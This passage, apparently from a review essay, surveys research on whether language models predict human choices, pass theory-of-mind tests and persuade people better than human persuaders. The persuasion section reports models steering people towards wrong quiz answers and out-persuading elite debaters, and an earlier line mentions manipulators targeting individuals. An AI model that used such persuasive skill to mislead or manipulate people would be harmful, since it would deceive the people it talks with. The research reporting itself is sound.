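A more serious problem is that the model's predicted effects were around twice the real ones, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary. If two messages shift opinion by 1 and 3 points, forecasts of 2 and 6 correlate perfectly with the real effects but would still badly mislead a campaign deciding whether either message is worth paying for. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones gave better results than using either alone, which suggests that the model and people make somewhat different mistakes.

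A model that simulates people's answers well may still be bad at predicting how those answers change. Suppose 70% of people support a policy without seeing a message about it, and 72% support it after seeing the message. A simulation that predicts 70% for both groups is nearly right about the level of support but misses the message's entire effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports this kind of failure in data on 11 interventions and 59,508 people in 62 countries. Choosing the prompts that gave the most realistic answers made the estimates of the effects less accurate.

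Models also seem to do worse when an effect depends on circumstances. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues tried to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a reminder helps forgetful people but annoys everyone else. A forecaster who understood the average person well but knew little about how people differ would show this pattern.

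### Predicting one choice at a time

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model built to predict individual decisions. The team wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including the instructions and every choice made by the 60,092 participants, more than ten million choices in all. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict those choices, adding only 0.15% more parameters. They held back a tenth of the participants' data for testing.

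They scored the predictions with the same penalty that pretraining uses. An average penalty of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ for the choice the person actually made (strictly, the geometric mean), which gives these figures:

| Test | Centaur | Llama, without the extra training | Psychologists' specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
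| Familiar experiment with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine game with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions, a subject left out of training | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Llama's column matters more for the claim about text. Llama was trained mainly to predict text, yet on average it came within about a point of the specialised models, each of which psychologists had designed for one kind of experiment.

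Much of the criticism concerns what a good score means. Centaur predicts each choice from a record of everything the participant has done so far. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and predicting that requires little understanding of psychology. In a harder test, the model plays the whole experiment itself, with only its own earlier choices to go on. Binz and colleagues tried this with a game of choosing between two slot machines, and Centaur scored 54.1 on average against 52.8 for people, with a similar amount of deliberate exploration. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), however, reports that Centaur predicted choices much better than it generated them, even on tasks from its own training. On a card-sorting test from outside that training, a specialised model was better at both predicting and generating choices, and Centaur was more likely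 than people to keep applying old rules after they had stopped working.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for whether a system can predict people. Still, a predictor without the right mechanism is likely to fail when conditions change. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful for a task similar to those it was trained on, and recommends using human participants for less similar tasks.

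### Simulating a particular person

Predicting how Americans as a group will react to a message is easier than predicting how one of them will. Park and colleagues tried to predict individuals by interviewing 1,052 people and building a simulation of each from the interview. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that their simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

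The baseline is sensible, because people are inconsistent and no simulation should be expected to match them better than they match themselves. But the 85% is measured relative to that consistency, so it isn't the share of answers the simulations got right. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulations would get 68% right. Some of that would come from knowing what most people say, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the simulations had learned about each person.

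Later results are discouraging on this point. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores before asking them to predict that person's choices in psychology experiments. This information made almost no difference, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (September 2026) reported on another study, which found that "digital twins" don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

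These findings don't flatly contradict Park's. A long interview contains far more about someone than a list of demographic facts, and answers to an opinion survey are closer to what people say in interviews than to button presses in a laboratory. Still, the evidence that models can predict groups is much stronger than the evidence that they can tell individuals apart. Predicting groups is enough for a manipulator who writes to millions, but not for one who targets a single engineer.

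### What later training does

If a model of people comes from predicting text, then training an AI to do something else might damage it. Binz and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper with a larger collection of experiments, covering 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They compared base models from three open families with versions that had been trained further, which predicted people less well in almost every comparison. Training to follow instructions made predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training to reason made them worse by 0.14. These losses are small, but Centaur's extra training had improved on Llama by only 0.20 on the earlier collection.

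Base models kept improving from one generation to the next. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model has absorbed people's characteristic mistakes and later training replaces them with correct answers.

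Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much larger effect in games that last several rounds. They compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its later, aligned version, on 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining, negotiating, buying from a seller who might be lying, or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base models predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the aligned versions did better on games played once, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the longer games.

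Their explanation is that later training pushes a model towards how people ought to behave. That is often a decent guide to how people do behave when a game is played only once. After a few rounds, though, people bear grudges, and someone who feels cheated may turn down an offer that would leave them better off. A model trained on polite and sensible answers underestimates this spite.

Base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 when Shapira and colleagues asked the models outright to predict what a human would do in the bargaining and negotiation games. This counts against the explanation, suggested by the persona account, that the later models still know how people behave and are simply answering as the Assistant, who is polite and sensible. But the researchers read each prediction from the probabilities of the next token, without letting the models reason first, so they may have missed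 knowledge the models have. Later training also helped OLMo 2 with the hardest false-belief passages, so it can apparently make a model better at working out what someone believes and worse at imitating what people do.

The comparisons require access to base models, so they cover open model families and not the strongest commercial systems. They do show that AI can advance without getting steadily better at predicting people. The loss isn't inevitable, though, since Centaur's extra training improved its predictions even on experiments that weren't in its training data.

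### Where the text runs out

If models learn about people by predicting text, they should be strong where people write a great deal and weak where behaviour leaves no text. People often write about their opinions, excuses, quarrels and love affairs, but seldom about which way they turned on entering a shop or how long they hesitated before lying to a friend. They also leave out what embarrasses them, so what a model learns from text depends partly on what people are willing to admit.

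Some of the evidence fits this view. In survey experiments, where GPT-4 did so well, participants read a text and answer questions about it. Bickley warns that simulated respondents may be least reliable on new issues and for groups poorly represented online. The Nature study found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican respondents than for others.

But people seem to describe enough of their behaviour for a model to guess some of the rest. *The AI interviewer* also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which language models predicted the results of 276 economics field experiments with about 78% accuracy, and field experiments usually measure what people do. Centaur was trained only to predict people's choices, but its uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it.

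## Do language models understand minds? The tests and the doubts

Many psychologists and computer scientists suspect that language models predict people without understanding minds, much as someone with a long record of tides can predict the next high water without knowing about the moon. A model trained on millions of stories can predict how they usually go, so it does well on familiar ones and goes wrong when a small detail changes the outcome. On this view, models don't yet understand minds, so the question of whether they learned to do so early or late doesn't apply.

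### The popcorn bag

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks. One kind of task was the story of the moved object, with a cat in place of Sally's marble. In the other, a character finds a mislabelled container, and the model has to predict what the character thinks is inside. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reused his stories, reports twenty of each kind. Keller and Eisenmann note that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote all forty, so that no model could have memorised them.

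Kosinski at first put the best model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, at about the level of a nine-year-old. The version of his study published in 2024 covered 11 models. In it, the newer GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, comparable to a six-year-old, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Since the newer model was matched to a younger age, these ages must depend a good deal on the method.

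Kosinski, who trusted these tasks, thought the results meant psychologists should either grant that language models have a theory of mind or stop using the tasks to decide what children understand.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) answered that a task can be a good test for children but a poor one for machines, because it is reasonable to consider how each is likely to reach its answers. He then altered Kosinski's stories in ways that shouldn't confuse anyone who understands minds.

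In one of the original tests, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, reads the label. When continuing a sentence about what Sam believes, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. It also gave the bag's actual contents, "popcorn", a probability of 100% when Sam opened the bag and looked inside.

Ullman made the bag out of transparent plastic and left the rest nearly unchanged. To answer correctly now, a reader has to realise that clear plastic shows what is behind it, that Sam is looking at the bag because she reads its label, and that she therefore sees popcorn. She no longer has a false belief, only a puzzling label. GPT-3.5 continued the two stories like this:

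| Sentence to continue | Original bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| She believes that the bag is full of… | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% |
| She is delighted with her find. She loves eating… | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |

In the transparent bag story, GPT-3.5 was wrong about what Sam believes but mostly right about what she was delighted to find, although her delight depends on her belief. Ullman originally reported that it failed on both sentences, but he later traced the second failure to a stray double space in the middle of the story. The extra space changed the answer GPT-3.5 favoured from "popcorn" to "chocolate", which would not happen to a reader who was following Sam's thoughts.

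The model also got other altered versions wrong. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when she believed a friend who had told her to ignore the label. It still gave "chocolate" 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the cat story, it gave a 99% probability that the man who had moved the cat would think the cat was still in the old place.

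Ullman thought a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. Suppose a program answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and then can't do 213 × 261. The failure suggests it has only memorised the easy answers, so nobody would average the results and credit it with 99% success at multiplication.

### How people did on the same tests

The comparison with multiplication holds only if the altered stories test the same ability as the originals. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, checked this by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. They found that models often failed because they didn't make the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann add that many of the errors went away once the story spelled this out. If a model can infer that people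 believe what they see, but not that Sam can see the popcorn, its error has more to do with plastic bags than with minds. This explains the failures on the transparent-bag story, but not those on the stories with the friend's advice or the label in Sam's own handwriting.

Ullman also assumed that people would pass. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and gave 757 of the people alterations like his. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the people failed on half of the alterations too. People and models may have failed for different reasons; for instance, a reader who recognises the story may skim past the words about clear plastic. Still, if ordinary adults fail a test, a machine's failure on it can't show on its own that the machine lacks an ability they have.

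The main part of the study was a set of five tests. Besides false-belief stories, it had stories about irony, hints (a friend who says it's hot in here wants the window open), "strange stories" about things like misdirection, and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Each model took every test 15 times, and about 50 people took each one. This is how the models compared with people:

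| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | same | same | same |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints | better | same | worse |
| Strange stories | better | same | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | worse | better |

On the false-belief test, people and models all scored close to 100%. Critics have suggested that GPT-4 had memorised these well-known tests, but Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items with the same logic, and GPT-4 did no worse on them. On a test that Chen and colleagues built from scratch, however, GPT-4 scored about ten points below people on every task, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

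The scores on the faux pas test ranked GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B in the wrong order, with LLaMA2-70B on top. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test-taker must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but it usually said the story didn't give enough information about what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It could infer what Lisa probably knew, but its answers to the original question were too cautious. The correct answer to that question is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model biased towards that answer gets a high score. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B had this bias.

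### What Amy thinks Ben thinks

Winnie Street of Google and colleagues went further than Strachan's team, reporting that the best language models matched adults on higher-order questions, which are about what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on. Their test has seven stories and seventy true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states.

In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubt that such questions require as much reasoning as their wording implies. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and all know that the others watched, then the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is simply where the cake is.

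They measure the real difficulty by counting the events that a question depends on. For a question that names $k$ people in a chain, let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief formed by the first $j$ of them. The effective order is the number of different events:

$$r=|\{s_1,\dots,s_k\}|\le k.$$

In the window version of the marble story, the question "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" names two people. Anne's own belief depends on the marble's move to the box. Her belief about Sally's belief depends on the last thing she thinks Sally saw, which was the marble going into the basket. Two events matter, so the effective order is 2. If Sally had watched the move and Anne had known it, both beliefs would depend on that move alone, and the effective order would be 1. Someone could then answer correctly by naming the marble's real location, without considering either character.

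You et al. measured the effective order of questions in existing tests. In Hi-ToM, a popular test, only 3 of the 120 questions with four nested beliefs have an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question. In the test by Street et al., no statement has an effective order above three, and the story sometimes states the nested thought outright, so one sentence is enough to resolve several levels. The adults took the same test, so the finding that models matched them still holds, but it shows much less about deep nesting than it seemed to.

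For their own test, You and colleagues planned who knows what before they wrote the stories, so that each level of belief depends on a different event. They gave it to four recent models in September 2026, without extended thinking, and also to 20 people. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
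| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The comparison favors the models, because the people read only three of the stories and couldn't look back at them while answering, whereas a model can use the whole text. But the table doesn't support the idea that models fail where ordinary adults succeed. People also relied on shortcuts when they could. At the fourth order, they got 41.7% of answers right on comparison questions that didn't need all four levels, and 6.7% on those that did.

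When the models had time to reason, their average rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. Much of their trouble therefore came from tracking a long chain in one go, which most people can't do either.

You and colleagues also examined the mistakes of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On second-order questions, most of their wrong answers gave the belief of the last person named. Most of the children who failed the chocolate task had made the same mistake.

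### Forty-six kinds of task

Psychologists have dozens of tests of theory of mind besides false-belief tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, based on 46 types of task. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while the best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%.

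Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. They did worst on questions about what someone else can see, with a median score of about 20%. Guessing would have given 25%, since each question had four options. The people who checked the questions found the ones about seeing among the easiest, and two annotators working separately always agreed on the answers to them.

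Some models also did better on tasks that children learn later than on ones they learn earlier. Toddlers understand that someone else may like a food they find disgusting. Qwen-7B-Chat got 5% on that task and 71% on hidden emotions, which children understand years later. GPT-5.1 did well overall but scored only 62% on judging whether someone knows something based on whether they could see it, compared with 96% on hidden emotions.

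Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. They may be right, but some of the failures have a simpler explanation. To say what a scene looks like from the other side of a table, a model has to rotate the scene. If it can't, it will answer wrongly even if it understands that people know what they see. The 62% result is harder to explain this way, because that task tests the link between seeing and knowing. But the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and the other results in this section suggest that this makes them much less accurate.

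### From answering questions to playing games

In nearly all these tests, the model reads about people and answers questions about them. Riemer and colleagues call such benchmarks broken because they measure literal rather than functional theory of mind. But their example is the failure of LLaMA-2, a model from 2023, at rock-paper-scissors.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested newer models with a game of coordination. Two of the researchers, Street and Keeling, had also worked on the study that found adult-level performance. Two copies of a model play together without communicating, and they win if they choose the same word from a list. One copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the list is "bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches". What they should choose depends on what each knows:

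| What the players know | Expected choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It suits both of them |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | scalpel | The surgeon can't guess "fabric", so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It has nothing to do with either job |

A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice people make because they expect others to expect it. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

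Gemini 3.1 Pro played almost perfectly when both players knew each other's jobs and when only one did. It struggled when neither did, unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models met on the expected word in only 20–30% of games in which one player knew more. They usually failed to account for what the other player didn't know, so the tailor would choose "fabric". In many games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word, which is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind that worried Riemer.

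Most of the models that failed were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also used it to write the word lists. Nobody tested people on the game, either. Two strangers could reasonably settle on "bicycle", but they could also reasonably settle on "stitches", which connects the scalpel with the fabric. Without human scores, it's hard to tell whether a model that picks "stitches" has misunderstood anything.

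*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. In one of its two games, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's habits, so the player had to anticipate it. People averaged 0.55 points a round. GPT-5 averaged 0.53, which isn't significantly different, and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average rose to 0.56.

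This looks like knowledge that GPT-4.1 had but didn't use until instructed to. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the same instruction also raised DeepSeek's chat model from 0.36 to 0.50, even though its predictions were no better than chance. Without the instruction, DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round. Any variety helps against an employer that learns, so DeepSeek could gain points by becoming less predictable without understanding the employer any better.

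The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed as letters so that models couldn't rely on what they had read about it. The opponents were three programs of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. It did best against the most sophisticated program, while people did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated. This is a large improvement on LLaMA-2. But people had three seconds for each move, while GPT-5 had no time limit. The opponents also followed fixed rules, which are easier to work out than what a resentful colleague will do.

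### An argument that models have no theory of mind

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, make the most careful case for the sceptical view. They don't demand that a model think as people do. They ask whether it has any theory at all of how minds work. Their argument comes to this:

1. To have a theory of mind is to have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions.
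2. Anyone with such a model applies it in the same way to different situations, and can reason with it in both directions, from minds to actions and from actions to minds.
3. GPT-4o does neither consistently.

So GPT-4o has no theory of mind, and Muchovej and colleagues expect the same of other language models.

Their evidence comes from two small invented worlds. In one, Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The model is told what Jason likes and what he thinks is in each container, and predicts which he will open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks it has something he likes and the box doesn't. A rule that combines beliefs, desires and effort fitted GPT-4o's predictions better than any simpler rule did. The model also did better than it would have by always answering "box", which is right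 in 85% of cases.

The other world is a film festival. One film starts in five minutes and another in ninety, each lasts two hours, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking and genres replace fruit, so every case in the first world has a counterpart in the second. If GPT-4o used the same model of Jason's mind in both worlds, the correlation between its answers in the two should be close to 1. It was 0.48 for predictions of what he would do, 0.78 for inferences about his beliefs and 0.18 for inferences about his desires.

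The two worlds aren't quite equivalent, however. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that contains both fruits, so he has no need to cross the room for a basket of apples. But if he dislikes romance and the early film is an action romance, he would have to sit through the romance, so a sensible person might expect him to wait for the pure action film. Someone who made this one exception but otherwise answered the same way in both worlds would have a correlation of about 0.78 between their answers, instead of 1. GPT-4o's correlation was well below that, at 0.48, so it was probably inconsistent, but less so than it would seem from comparing 0.48 with 1.

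To test whether GPT-4o could reason in both directions, the researchers compared its predictions with its explanations. By Bayes' rule, with everything else about the situation fixed,

$$P(\text{belief}\mid\text{action})\propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{belief})\,P(\text{belief}).$$

Suppose Jason dislikes oranges, and the model predicts a 90% chance that he will cross the room if he believes the box holds only oranges, and a 10% chance otherwise. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, then after seeing him cross the room, the model should give a 90% probability that he believes the box holds only oranges. GPT-4o's explanations didn't match its own predictions in this way. It also fell short on an easier test, which required only that the beliefs and desires it attributed to Jason would lead him to do what he did.

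### Would people be consistent enough?

Muchovej and colleagues wanted near-perfect consistency, but they didn't give these tests to people, and other studies suggest that people wouldn't meet a strict enough standard for theory of mind either. In Strachan's study, people who understand false beliefs failed on half of the altered stories. When people took opinion surveys twice, two weeks apart, they didn't fully reproduce their own answers. In rock-paper-scissors, people adapted well to the simplest opponent but didn't adapt reliably to the cleverest one.

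A sceptic can reply that people's mistakes are lapses. Someone who overlooks the clear plastic will see the mistake when it's pointed out and get the next story right, because they understood all along. This is a good reply, but it also applies to some models. GPT-4 could work out what Lisa probably knew about the curtains, and showed it as soon as the question was phrased differently. A test in which people and models answer the same questions about Jason, with the same chance to think and correct themselves, would settle the matter.

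### Does understanding minds take a special mechanism?

The demand for a causal model is partly a matter of definition, and looking inside a language model shows why it's hard to apply. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief stories. They found a group of components in its middle layers that tracks whether a representation differs from reality, and a separate group in later layers that retrieves the answer word.

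The same mechanism also works on false photographs, such as a picture taken before someone moved the marble, which still shows it in the basket. It even works on tasks that describe no situation and don't use ordinary language. This breadth is not a good reason to doubt that the model reasons about minds, because a belief is a kind of representation, and an outdated belief is wrong for the same reason as an old photograph. A general method for handling outdated representations is a good way to work out where Sally will look, and is quite different from having memorised her story. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specifically for beliefs.

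General machinery of this kind may not be enough for a full theory of mind, because Sally has desires and a photograph doesn't. Muchovej and colleagues have a practical reason for insisting on a real theory. If a system has one, people can be more confident that it will judge sensibly in situations unlike those it was trained on. A system with a separate habit for each kind of situation might do very well until it met a new kind. This is a reason to test models on new kinds of situation, and a model that kept passing such tests would be useful, or dangerous, whether or not it had a real theory of mind.

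### Old failures and new models

Ullman foresaw that his results would become outdated. He compared testing language models to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth must fill a leaking basin, because by the time anyone shows that one system lacks an ability, people are claiming that the next one has it. He thought the argument for scepticism would still hold after the particular failures he found were fixed.

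Failures by particular models have not been a good guide to how later models would do. GPT-3.5 did worse than people on tests that GPT-4 passed at about the human level or above, and GPT-4.1 did worse than people on tests that GPT-5 passed at that level. Muchovej and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and took its predictions from the probabilities it gave to the next word, so it could not reason first. They expected other models to do similarly, because they thought language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical patterns, though they allowed that a larger model might develop a theory of mind. Their result is good evidence about GPT-4o answering at once, but weak evidence about a model from late 2026 that reasons before it answers.

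But at least one of the newest models is still inconsistent. You et al. gave 900 of their questions to the same four models, once with a blank to fill in and once with seven options. Claude Opus 5.5 got 34% right when it wrote the answer itself and 92% when it could choose. GPT-6 Sol barely changed, going from 55% to 58%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36% to 30%. The chance to rule out wrong options doesn't fully explain Opus 5.5's gain, because it should have helped every model. The form of the question affected Opus 5.5's score more than the number of minds in it did, so neither score alone is a safe measure of how well it tracks what people believe.

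## Persuasion: the ability forecasters thought safe from machines

Frey and Osborne expected persuasion to stay beyond computers for a decade or two. Persuasion is one of the easier social abilities to test, because anyone can see whether a persuader has changed a listener's mind. In recent experiments, language models have shifted the opinions of tens of thousands of people, and by 2026 they were more persuasive than champion debaters. These results don't prove that the models understand people well, because a persuader can succeed by knowing the subject without understanding the listener.

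### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some, picked at random, then talk with a persuader, while the others, the control group, talk about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Suppose the first group goes from 50 to 62 on average and the control group from 50 to 52. The persuasive effect is 10 percentage points, because people would have drifted by 2 points anyway. Everyone might have moved a little, so this doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

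A fair comparison of AI with human persuaders requires people who are trying hard to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. During the quiz, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, chatted with them and tried to steer them to a particular answer, which was correct for some questions and wrong for others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

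Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude wanted 67.52% of the time and the answer that human persuaders wanted 59.91% of the time, so Claude's advantage was

$$67.52-59.91=7.61\text{ percentage points}.$$

To judge whether this could be luck, we need to know how much quiz takers differed from each other. The standard deviations were 20.21 and 19.44 points, with about 348 people in each group, which gives a standard error of

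$$\sqrt{\frac{20.21^2}{348}+\frac{19.44^2}{348}}\approx 1.5.$$

The true advantage is probably between about 4.7 and 10.6 points, which is within two standard errors of the measured one, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

Many quiz takers would have chosen the persuader's answer without any help, so the 67.52% does not measure persuasion alone. When persuaders argued for the correct answer, Claude succeeded 88.61% of the time and people 85.13%. When they argued for the wrong answer, against what quiz takers knew, Claude's lead was larger, at 45.67% to 35.36%. But unlike the human persuaders' influence, Claude's faded as the quiz went on, perhaps because quiz takers noticed that their confident partner was often wrong.

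### From conspiracy theories to elections

One of the best-known experiments on AI persuasion involved believers in conspiracy theories, who are supposed to be very hard to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 of them discussed their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered each person evidence against their own version of the theory. Belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on the belief scale, and the effect was still there two months later. According to influential theories, evidence does little to change such beliefs because they satisfy psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that most believers had never heard evidence that was good and specific enough.

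*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that Costello and colleagues found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. They report that a corrected analysis gives results in the same direction and of much the same size, but the journal was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice. The main finding is probably sound, since several later experiments with other topics and models point the same way. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

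Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. Political advertising, by a realistic estimate, shifts vote choices by less than one point. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, presumably because most voters had thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

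Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They had also agreed to listen, whereas real voters can close the chat window. The experiments therefore measure how a conversation affects people who take part in it, but a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI persuades better than people do. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and that the information raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. Both figures describe the same result, because 64.4 to 35.6 is the same as 1.81 to 1. The comparison was with people who had no personal information,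 so it combines the effect of being GPT-4 with the effect of knowing something about the opponent, and doesn't show that GPT-4 uses such information better than a person would.

The advantage disappears when results are averaged across studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found an average difference between models and people of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the quiz experiment, the difference was about 0.38. Results varied widely between studies. Differences in the model, the topic and the format (a conversation or a single message) explained most of the variation, though the meta-analysis included few studies. Because the average includes older models and one-off messages, it is a poor guide to what a new model can do in conversation.

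Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the most demanding test so far, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The listeners rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a text conversation that typically took 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The human persuaders came from four groups:

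| Persuaders | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds, and roughly the best tenth qualified. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight hours of paid time researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, a gain that could be due to chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1.

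Besides these averages, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

In another experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 points. But it found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most, so attitude ratings may not show how well AI can persuade people to act.

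The team that tested the debaters therefore added a test with money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After each conversation, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

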